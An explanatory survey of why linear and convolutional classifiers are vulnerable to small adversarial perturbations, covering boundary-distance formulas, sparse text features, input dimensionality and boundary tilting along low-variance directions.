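# How correlated and sparse input features affect the adversarial vulnerability of linear and convolutional classifiers

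## Linear scores, small perturbations and two kinds of input

A classifier is a rule, usually fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each input to a class, such as "panda" or "wombat" for a photograph. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size and chosen to alter the classifier's decision. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, set three conditions for a successful one: the changed input lies within a stated distance of the original; both versions belong to the same class according to a ground truth, in practice a human observer; and the classifier labels the original correctly and the changed version wrongly. In their example, a neural network labels a picture of a panda as a wombat after barely visible noise is added.

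The second condition is needed because a classifier should change its answer when the true class of the input changes, for example from a panda to a wombat. A changed answer is a concern when the perturbation is label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the true class unchanged.

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the size of the smallest such perturbation, whereas for a deep network one can usually only search for it. Most theory on the subject starts from this formula. Linear classifiers also matter in practice, since email filters such as SpamAssassin have long relied on them.

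### The distance to the boundary

The numbers that describe an input are its features. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more. The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings it to this boundary.

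Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score by w·δ, whatever x was. To reach the boundary an attacker therefore needs w·δ = −f(x). Suppose the attacker has a perturbation budget ε, meaning that the size of δ may not exceed ε. The largest change in score that this budget buys is ε times a number that depends only on the weights and on the way one measures size. That number is the dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖∗. The attacker succeeds once ε‖w‖∗ reaches |f(x)|, and so

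boundary distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove this for all ℓp norms, where the dual of ℓp is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The discussion below mostly uses two of these norms.

An ℓ∞ budget allows all features to change at once, each by at most ε. The best attack moves each feature by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. Feature i then contributes ε|wᵢ| to the change in score, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Franceschi and colleagues prove this case by growing a cube around x until it touches the boundary and noting that the first contact includes a corner.

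An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The best attack is δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which moves along the weight vector to the boundary and so changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weights, ‖w‖₂. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) restates a lemma by Melachrinoudis that covers both cases. It says that the size of the change to feature i is proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1, where q is the order of the dual norm. With q = 1 all features change by the same amount, with q = 2 the changes are proportional to the weights, and as q grows they concentrate on the most heavily weighted feature.

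A classifier's vulnerability depends on its scores relative to the dual norm of w, so large weights alone do not make it vulnerable. Doubling w and b doubles both every score and the dual norm, which leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) points out that when features can only be 0 or 1, an ℓ∞ budget is useless because any change has size 1, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 measures reduce to counting the changed features. An ℓ0 budget limits that count directly.

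Suppose an email has a positive, "spam" score. Deleting a word with a positive weight lowers the score by that weight, and adding an absent word with a negative weight lowers it by the weight's absolute value. No other flip lowers the score. Because the effects add up, the attacker's best strategy is to make the useful flips in descending order of absolute weight until the score changes sign. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, derive an upper bound on the effect of K flips, which lower a linear score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. The bound may be loose for a particular email, since the words with the largest absolute weights may already be in the state that suits the attacker.

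As an example with four features, let w = (4, 2, −2, 1) and b = 0, so that ‖w‖₁ = 9 and ‖w‖₂ = 5. If the features are pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) has a score of 3. If they are words, the input (0, 1, 0, 1) also has a score of 3.

| Budget | Cheapest change | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (pixels) | −0.33, −0.33, +0.33, −0.33 | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |
| ℓ2 (pixels) | −0.48, −0.24, +0.24, −0.12 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
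| ℓ0 (words) | delete word 2, add word 3 | 2 flips |

The first word has the largest weight, but flipping it doesn't help the attacker because the word is absent and adding it would raise the score by 4. The two flips in the last row lower the score from 3 to 1 and then to −1.

With the score fixed at 3 and the Euclidean length of the weight vector fixed at 5, the ℓ∞ distance still depends on how the weight is distributed. It is 0.6 when all the weight is on one feature, (5, 0, 0, 0), and 0.3 when the weight is spread evenly, (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). The ℓ2 distance is 0.6 in both cases. For words, spreading the weight makes the classifier harder to defeat, because one well-chosen flip can defeat the concentrated classifier, while the even one takes at least two. Whether it is safer to spread weight over many features therefore depends on the type of perturbation budget, and a comparison between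 images and text that ignores this will be misleading.

The realistic budget depends on the attacker's task. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) argues that a spammer wants to alter as few words as possible, whereas someone attacking an image may prefer to change many or all pixels slightly. On handwritten digits, the many-pixel attack looks like a mild blur, while the few-pixel attack looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

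The formula also extends to some nonlinear classifiers. Many networks divide the input space into regions, and the score is exactly linear within each one. Petersen and Zech prove that if the region around an input x is large enough, and the true class does not change nearby, an adversarial example exists at a distance just over |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. The gradient, which lists the rate at which the score changes with each feature, replaces w in the formula.

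### Images: neighbours that vary together

A linear classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values. The small grey digits in the experiment above, from the standard MNIST collection, each have 784 values, one for each cell of a 28-by-28 grid. The sum w·x does not encode which pixels were neighbours, but the data still contain this information. In a photograph, for example, you can usually guess a pixel's brightness from the pixels around it.

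Covariance measures how two features vary together. It is the average, over many inputs, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to be high together and near zero if they vary independently. The covariances of all pairs of features form a square table, Σ, with each feature's variance on the diagonal. Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

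If we plot each photograph as a dot, with the brightness of one pixel on the horizontal axis and that of the pixel next to it on the vertical axis, the dots form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The long axis of the ellipse is the first principal component, along which both pixels brighten or darken together. The short axis is the second, along which one brightens while the other darkens. If each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the long axis and 0.1 along the short one. Full images have as many principal components as pixels. The components are perpendicular to one another and ranked by variance, and the data are uncorrelated along them.

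These directions determine how widely a classifier's scores spread over natural inputs. Let cᵢ be the part of the weight vector that lies along component i, and λᵢ the variance there. The variance of the score is then

wᵀΣw = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_d c_d²

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) applies this sum to pairs of classifiers whose weight vectors have the same ℓ2 norm but put their weight on different components. "Consistent attacks" are label-preserving perturbations. Perturbations within a given ℓ2 budget can move both scores equally far, but the scores vary by different amounts across natural inputs, so some theorists look for the source of vulnerability in low-variance directions.

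For images, the same directions can be described more visually, as striped patterns. Any row of pixels is a sum of such patterns, ranging from one with no stripes, through broad bands of light and dark, to one that alternates from each pixel to the next. In a row of four pixels, the two extremes are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The number of light-dark cycles across the image is the pattern's spatial frequency, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern an image contains. When neighbouring pixels are similar, most of the variance is at low frequencies. In an idealised image that wraps round at its edges, and in which the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them, the striped patterns are exact principal components. In real photographs the match is rough. A weight vector for images has one entry per pixel, so it can be broken down by frequency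 in the same way.

### Texts: long vectors of mostly zeros

The usual way to turn a text into features for a linear classifier is the bag of words, which assigns a feature to each word in a fixed dictionary and ignores word order. *Naive Bayes and Text Classification I* (2014) distinguishes two versions. In one, the feature counts how often the word occurs in the text. In the other, the feature is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The binary version is the relevant one here.

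*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) used a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails, the first 5,000 of which yielded a dictionary of more than 20,000 words. *Linear Learning with Sparse Data* (2016) estimates that a document contains perhaps a few hundred different words, so only one or two features in a hundred are non-zero. A classifier for these sparse inputs can still have a non-zero weight on every word in the dictionary.

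Words also vary together, though in groups rather than along a grid. Suppose "account" and "password" each appear in 10% of emails and both appear in 8%. If they occurred independently, both would appear in only 1%. Their covariance is therefore 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07, and their correlation is about 0.78. *Vector representations of text data in deep learning* (2019) mentions that synonyms get separate features, so some features are redundant, meaning that they carry largely the same information about the class. Redundant features need not be highly correlated, since synonyms may seldom appear in the same email. Zhang and colleagues cut their dictionary from over 20,000 words to 500 without a significant loss of accuracy. This is consistent with heavy redundancy, but it would also happen if most words had no bearing on spam.

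Someone attacking such a filter can misspell a suspicious word, for example writing "cheap" as "che4p", which turns a 1 into a 0, or insert words typical of legitimate mail, which turns 0s into 1s.

### Convolution and shared weights

Convolutional networks use the arrangement of pixels in a grid. A filter is a small set of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The filter (1, −1), moved along the row 5, 5, 9, 9, gives 0, −4, 0, so its output is nonzero only at the edge between the 5s and the 9s. The filter uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. A 3-by-3 filter therefore needs only nine weights, while a unit connected to all 784 pixels of a digit image needs 784. A convolutional network stacks layers of filters, normally with a nonlinear step between them, such as setting negative values to zero.

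A linear convolutional network is a convolutional network without the nonlinear steps. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, study a one-dimensional version in which each layer slides one filter round a circular input and a final layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs. Because every step is linear, the network computes a single score β·x, and the boundary-distance formula applies with β in place of w. Their filters are as wide as the input, which lets the network represent any linear classifier. They acknowledge that narrower filters, which are the norm in practice, may behave differently.

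Linear convolutional networks are worth studying because of how they train, even though they compute nothing that a plain linear classifier could not. Many different weight vectors can separate the same training examples perfectly, and which one training finds depends on the architecture, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains for linear networks in general. Two networks can therefore agree on every training example but have weight vectors with different dual norms, and so different distances to the decision boundary.

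### Training against the worst case, and the question

Adversarial training accounts for the attacker when choosing the weights, by fitting the classifier to the worst perturbation of each training example within a budget ε instead of the original example. With labels y of +1 and −1, y·f(x) is positive when the classifier is correct. By the argument above, the worst perturbation lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖∗. For a linear classifier to stay correct under this perturbation, y·f(x) must therefore exceed ε‖w‖∗ on each original example.

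Adversarial training is close to regularisation, a much older practice that adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training objective. Demontis, Russu and colleagues report a theorem by Xu and colleagues for the hinge loss, the penalty for errors and near-errors that support vector machines use. If the attacker has one total budget to divide among all the training examples, training against the worst-case attack is equivalent to regularised training under mild conditions. An ℓ2 attacker leads to the standard support vector machine, and an ℓ∞ attacker leads to a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Adversarial training gives each example its own budget, so the equivalence does not carry over exactly.

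A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, because it has no boundary to cross. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) therefore plots linear classifiers by both error rate and average robustness, and proves that some combinations are impossible. When the means of the two classes are close together, any linear classifier with a low error rate has a small boundary distance. Robustness comparisons therefore only make sense between classifiers of equal accuracy, and the question becomes which relations among the features make the boundary distance small.

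Possible causes of adversarial vulnerability include the large number of inputs, correlations that leave little natural variance in some directions, weak features that do predict the class, and the structure that convolution imposes. Redundancy may instead reduce vulnerability. More than one of these explanations may be correct. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), researchers no longer expect one explanation to account for all adversarial vulnerability.

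## The view that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs

An image classifier may take hundreds of thousands of numbers as input, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change all of them. On one view, the number of inputs is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, however the inputs are related. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known argument for this view in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, which are easy to fool when they have enough inputs. Before that paper, researchers had mostly suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

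### How small changes add up

The best ℓ∞ attack with budget ε moves a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn if there are n weights with an average absolute value of m. If ε and m stay the same as inputs are added, the change in score grows in proportion to n.

Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, gives an example with ten inputs. Every weight is +1 or −1, so m = 1, and the starting score is −3, which the classifier converts into a 5% probability of class 1. Changing each input by 0.5 in the right direction adds 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 to the score, raising it to 2 and the probability to 88%. With 10,000 inputs and the same starting score, changing each input by 0.0005 would have the same effect.

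Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically moves by about εm√n. In the 10,000-input case, that is 0.05 instead of 5.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST digits with logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. When distinguishing 3s from 7s, it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images, and 99% once each pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such changes are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. They also showed a successful attack on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's much larger photographs, with changes of only 0.007 per pixel.

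To attack deep networks, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. The attack moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. With ε = 0.25, this one-step attack gave a deep network an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, compared with 99.9% for a linear classifier of all ten digits. The paper concluded that linear classifiers lack the capacity to resist, because a linear function cannot stay constant around each training example and still give different outputs for different examples. The gap between the two error rates is weak evidence for this, since a one-step attack is better suited to a linear classifier than to a deep one.

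Karpathy also trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier has 12,288 inputs (three colour values for each pixel) and a separate weight vector for each of 1,000 classes. Adding a small fraction of the "goldfish" weights to a photograph of something else makes the classifier label it "goldfish". Even on unaltered photographs, its top prediction is right only 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

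Karpathy also varied the strength of regularisation. Strong regularisation gave smooth weights and 1.6% accuracy, and the changes needed to fool the classifier were noticeable. Very weak regularisation gave 2.8% accuracy, and almost invisible changes produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. Both classifiers have 12,288 inputs, so the number of inputs cannot explain the difference between them.

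### What happens to the clean score

The attack succeeds when εmn exceeds the clean score, which is the score of the unchanged input. The argument therefore needs an assumption about how the clean score changes as n grows. For example, if m = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the attack moves the score by 0.5 with 100 inputs and by 50 with 10,000. If the clean score is 5 with 100 inputs, the attack fails at that size. With 10,000 inputs, it succeeds only if the clean score is below 50.

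| Growth of the clean score | Clean score with 10,000 inputs | Attack as a share of the clean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | rises from 10% to 1,000% |
| In proportion to √n | 50 | rises from 10% to 100% |
| In proportion to n | 500 | stays at 10% |

The middle row applies if the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because their contributions to the score then partly cancel. The last row applies if every new input is a copy of an old one and gets the same weight. So the relations among the inputs matter, because they help determine the clean score.

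Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that if weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the number of inputs grows, the clean score grows as fast as the effect of the attack. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, added slight noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required an ℓ2 budget of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images have 51 times as many inputs.

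Interpolation produces pixels that nearly repeat their neighbours, so this experiment approximates the case in the last row of the table. It refutes the claim that extra inputs always make a linear classifier more vulnerable, but it does not show what happens when the extra pixels carry new detail.

### Why random weights give √d

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) defend a corrected form of the view in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They point out that m normally changes as the number of inputs, d, increases.

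Before training, the weights of a network are random numbers, and designers choose their scale so that signals neither explode nor die out on the way through the layers. Consider a single neuron with d inputs, each about 1 in size:

1. The output is a sum of d random terms, so its variance is about d times the variance of one weight.
2. To keep the variance of the output at about 1, the designer gives each weight a variance of 1/d. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d.
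3. An ℓ∞ attacker gains about ε/√d from each input, and d inputs together give d × ε/√d = ε√d.

This common way of setting the weights keeps the clean score at about 1 for any d, and so supplies the assumption missing from Goodfellow's argument. The boundary distance then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and one of 256 by 256 has 196,608, which is 64 times as many. If m were fixed, the attack would be 64 times as effective on the larger image, but the corrected calculation gives a factor of 8.

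Correlations among the pixels do not affect this result. The variance of the score contains a term for every pair of inputs, but these terms average to zero when the weights are independent random numbers with a mean of zero, however strongly the inputs are correlated. After training, the weights are no longer independent because they have been fitted to the data.

For deep networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measure vulnerability by how much an attack raises the loss. A small attack of size ε raises it by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. They call this increase first-order vulnerability because the estimate ignores curvature. Their theorem gives the size of the gradient for ReLU networks with random weights.

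The proof computes the gradient of an output with respect to a pixel by adding up the contributions of all paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any neuron along it is inactive. In a network with d inputs, one layer of h neurons and a single output, h paths lead from each pixel to the output. The standard scaling gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, and the proof assumes that half of the neurons are active, independently of the weights. The average squared contribution of a path is therefore 1/d × 1/h, and the h paths from a pixel add up to 1/d. The width h cancels, as do the widths of all the layers in deeper networks. The gradient at each pixel thus has a typical size of 1/√d, and an ℓ∞ attack has an effect proportional to √d. The same holds for an ℓ2 attack if its budget grows with √d, which allows the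 same average change per pixel at every image size.

Because only the scaling matters, the theorem covers both convolutional and fully connected layers. It does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The result changes for average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean. The fixed weights in a pooling layer are smaller than the random ones, so the gradients should shrink. In an experiment with 20 networks per design, average pooling made networks harder to attack, but by less than the theory predicts.

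### Trained networks at different image sizes

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, to test whether the effect that the theorem predicts for random weights persists after training. They enlarged the images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. They also spaced out the filter weights so that each filter covered the same part of the picture at every size. The attacker could change each pixel by 0.08% of its range.

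After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradients on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy was the same at all four image sizes. On the training images, the gradients shrank during training and became independent of image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training examples, networks tend to revert to the properties they had before training.

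Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. At every size, the networks could reach essentially the same combinations of accuracy and vulnerability. When an image is enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying, each pixel becomes 64 copies, and a linear classifier that gives each copy 1/64 of the original weight has the same scores and the same ‖w‖₁. A classifier as robust as the original therefore exists at every size, but ordinary training does not produce it. Training the support vector machine in Tanay and Griffin's experiment probably did, because the penalty on large weights favours spreading weight evenly over near-copies.

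Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test with images whose extra pixels held real detail. They took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, each 256 by 256 pixels, and shrank them to produce the smaller images. Vulnerability again rose with image size. With adversarial training, however, classifiers achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones.

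Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the correlation between pixels increases with resolution, and that higher resolution should intuitively make classification easier. They therefore attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers, unlike theorists who derive it from concentration of measure, a geometric property of data spread out over many dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that attacks become easier as images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side, but they could not settle whether geometry or network design is responsible, which is still an open question.

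Researchers also disagree about how far a linear calculation applies to trained deep networks. In CIFAR-10 networks trained in several different ways, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the path from an image towards its adversarial version and found that it crossed many linear regions, more than a path in a random direction did. It concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow's explanation. The two findings are compatible if the slope changes often but only slightly, or if the first-order estimate holds mainly for very small budgets.

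### Linear classifiers that are not especially fragile

If linearity were to blame, a linear classifier should be easier to fool than a deep network with the same inputs. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) compared logistic regression with a convolutional network on MNIST digits. For each classifier, they took 125 correctly labelled digits, picked a wrong label for each at random, and searched for the smallest distortion that would produce it. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the distortions had an average standard deviation of 18.3 for logistic regression and 23.0 for the convolutional network. This difference was unremarkable given the variation between images, and Tabacof and Valle concluded that logistic regression seemed no more susceptible.

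They even call it apparently more robust, but the distortions do not support that. They also added random noise to the adversarial images, and a little noise returned more of them to the correct class with logistic regression than with the convolutional network. That test measures how stable the adversarial images are, not how far the original images are from the decision boundary. The comparison is also uneven, because logistic regression had an error rate of 7.5% and the convolutional network 0.8%.

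The result is evidence against linearity as the cause of adversarial vulnerability, but it is consistent with the view that the number of inputs matters, since both classifiers had 784 inputs. For a deep ImageNet network with 146,523 inputs, the standard deviation of the distortions was 1.9, about a twelfth of the figure for the MNIST network. The √d rule predicts about a fourteenth. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two networks also differ in design, images and number of classes.

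Tanay and Griffin constructed a linear classifier with many inputs and no adversarial examples. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. If the weights on the right are exactly equal, the ℓ∞ boundary distance is 0.5, however many pixels the image has. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the whole right half grey, which would also leave a person unsure of the class.

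The 5,000 pixels on the right are perfectly correlated, and the two classes differ strongly on all of them, so the clean score grows with the number of pixels as fast as the attack's effect on it. Natural images rarely meet these conditions. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation of vulnerability, boundary tilting, concerns the directions along which the data hardly vary.

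## The view that correlated inputs leave low-variance directions open to attack

When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, natural inputs hardly vary in some directions, but an attacker can change an input in those directions as easily as in any other. Tanay and Griffin argue that classifiers are vulnerable when they put a lot of weight on these low-variance directions. The weight hardly changes the scores of natural inputs, so it has little effect on test accuracy, but it brings the decision boundary close to every input. They call this boundary tilting.

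### How a boundary tilts

In a simple two-dimensional example, the data form a long, flat band, so the horizontal feature varies widely and the vertical one hardly at all. One class is in the left half and the other is in the right. A vertical boundary through the middle separates the classes, and most points are far from it. If we rotate the boundary about the centre of the band until it is nearly horizontal, it still crosses the band at about the same place, so almost every point keeps its label. But a small vertical change would now move most points across the boundary.

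Tanay and Griffin calculate how many points change label. Let V be the variance along the band and v the variance across it. As the boundary rotates, the weight vector turns away from the band and towards the low-variance direction. For normally distributed data, turning it from an angle α to an angle β changes the label of this share of the points:

[arctan(√(v/V) · tan β) − arctan(√(v/V) · tan α)] / π

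In their example, v is a millionth of V. Turning the weight vector from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but it reduces the average distance to the boundary by 84% if the class means differ only along the band. When v is zero, no point changes label, however close the angle comes to 90°.

### The ceiling set by the class means

The natural standard of comparison is the centroid classifier, whose weights point from one class mean to the other. To see why, count the distance to the boundary as positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. For two equally common classes with means μ₊ and μ₋, the average of this signed ℓ2 distance is

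½(w·μ₊ + b)/‖w‖₂ − ½(w·μ₋ + b)/‖w‖₂ = w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/(2‖w‖₂) = ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ cos δ

where δ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the class means. The constant b cancels. Since cos δ is at most 1, no linear classifier can have an average signed distance greater than half the distance between the class means, and only weights in the centroid direction reach this ceiling. No training method can raise it.

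Tanay and Griffin call δ the deviation angle and use it to measure vulnerability, but they derive it differently. They reflect the mean of one class across the boundary, which gives a point with the opposite score. If the reflection lands on the mean of the other class, the classifier is as robust as a linear one can be. If it lands close to where it started, a tiny change was enough to reverse the score. Their measure compares the distance from the first mean to its reflection with the distance between the two class means, and it reduces to δ when the boundary passes near the midpoint between those means.

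*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proves a closely related bound. The paper counts every distance as positive, even for misclassified inputs, so the average can slightly exceed the ceiling. For balanced classes and b = 0, the bound is half the distance between the class means plus 2MR, where R is the error rate and M is the maximum length of an input.

The same paper measures how close real classifiers come to the ceiling, after scaling every image to length 1. For linear support vector machines, the table compares the average distance from an image to the classifier's boundary with the ceiling and with the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class.

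| Task | Test error | Boundary distance | Ceiling | Nearest image of other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4s and 5s | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Airplanes and cars | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Tilting roughly halved the distance. The closeness of the class means matters more here, because it limits the maximum distance to a fifth or less of the distance between images of different classes.

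In an artificial example from the paper, two classes look very different but have similar means. Each image contains one line, either vertical or horizontal. Images with vertical lines are brighter throughout by a small amount a, and images with horizontal lines are darker by the same amount. The lines occur at every position, so they average out and the class means differ only in brightness. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by using brightness, but its average boundary distance cannot exceed a√d, where d is the number of pixels. For four-pixel images with a = 0.05, this limit is 0.1. A quadratic classifier, which detects the direction of the line by multiplying pairs of pixels, has a boundary distance of about 0.71 on the same images. The limit for linear classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how robust other classifiers could be.

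Random noise would not show how close the boundary is, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. The classifier for 4s and 5s withstood random noise with an average length of 0.97, twelve times the distance to its decision boundary.

### An example with two correlated features

A small example shows why an accurate classifier might tilt. Suppose that two features each have a variance of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.95, and that they are normally distributed. The class means are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), and the classes are equally common. The most accurate rule then has weights Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of the positive class and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance table:

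Σ⁻¹μ = (1 − 0.95 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²) = (2.46, −1.54)

The second weight is negative even though the second feature tends to be higher in the positive class. Most of the variation within a class raises or lowers both features together, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. Scores in the positive class average 1.23, with a standard deviation of 1.11. An input from this class is classified correctly if its score is less than 1.11 standard deviations below the average, which is the case 86.6% of the time. The centroid rule adds the features instead, so the shared variation remains. Its average score is 1.64, but the standard deviation is 1.78.

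| Correlation | Rule | Weights, up to scale | Accuracy | ℓ2 distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Most accurate | (2.46, −1.54) | 86.6% | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | Centroid | (1, 0.8) | 82.2% | 1.28 |
| 0 | Both | (1, 0.8) | 90.0% | 1.28 |

The most accurate rule deviates from the centroid direction by 71°, and cos 71° is about a third, so the distance from the class mean (1, 0.8) to its boundary is about a third of the maximum of 1.28. An attacker's shortest move from the mean to that boundary lowers the first feature by 0.36 and raises the second by 0.22. Under the centroid rule, the shortest move lowers both features to zero. Without correlation, the centroid rule is also the most accurate one.

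In this example, the most accurate rule gains 4.4 percentage points of accuracy but loses two-thirds of its distance. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the attacker, and the best rule for a given ℓ2 budget lies between the two.

### Tilting that improves accuracy and tilting that does not

Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples by how a classifier's deviation angle affects its accuracy. Those that affect the centroid classifier itself are type 0. As the angle grows, the error rate can fall until it reaches the lowest value that any linear classifier achieves. Classifiers up to that angle have type 1 adversarial examples, and the most accurate rule in the two-feature example is exactly at that angle. Classifiers that deviate further have type 2 adversarial examples, and for each of them, another classifier with a smaller deviation angle is at least as accurate.

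They attribute type 2 to overfitting, and demonstrate it with the images described earlier, which have a noisy left half and a right half that is all black or all white. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels, so no linear rule could do better than a 2.5% error rate on new images. With regularisation, a support vector machine deviated from the centroid direction by only 3°. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and deviated by 87°. This is possible because the right-hand pixels are perfectly correlated. In a clean image they are all equal, so weights on them that sum to zero don't affect the score, and the classifier can use such weights to fit the noise images.

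Tanay and Griffin then trained support vector machines on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle was 4° at the strongest level and 83° at the weakest. By the formula above, the average signed distance fell from almost its maximum to an eighth of it. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. Below that level, training error approached zero while test error rose.

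To find out where the extra weight went, they took the part of each weight vector perpendicular to the centroid direction and divided it among 27 groups of principal components, ordered by variance. At moderate regularisation, most of this weight was on high-variance components, and at the most accurate setting it was roughly proportional to the spread of the data in each group. At weak regularisation, it moved to low-variance components. The classifiers never had weight on components with zero variance, because weight there cannot improve the fit.

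Regularisation stopped working when Tanay and Griffin whitened the inputs. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, divides the data along each principal component by its standard deviation, so that all components have the same variance. The penalty then applies to weights on the rescaled components, and a modest weight on a component with a tiny standard deviation becomes enormous when converted back to pixels. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but its deviation angle was almost exactly 90°, and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to reverse its classification. The variance in the responsible components came entirely from rounding errors, which whitening had magnified.

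Tanay and Griffin suggest that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, because their perturbations, like those of other type 2 examples, are faint, high-frequency and meaningless to a person. This is weak evidence, since perturbations with different causes could look alike.

### Tilting a classifier on purpose

If natural data barely vary in some direction, someone could deliberately add to a classifier's weights in that direction. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) did this with a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s. They replaced its weights w with w + ku, where u is the last principal component of the training images and lies in border pixels that the digits never touch. The error rate stayed at 2.0% for five values of k from 0 to 100, but the perturbation needed to reverse the score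 of an image x has length 2|w·x| / ‖w + ku‖₂, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

They also changed the first layer of a four-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers so that it responded strongly to 32 low-variance components of the images. Accuracy remained at 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 perturbation that fooled the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

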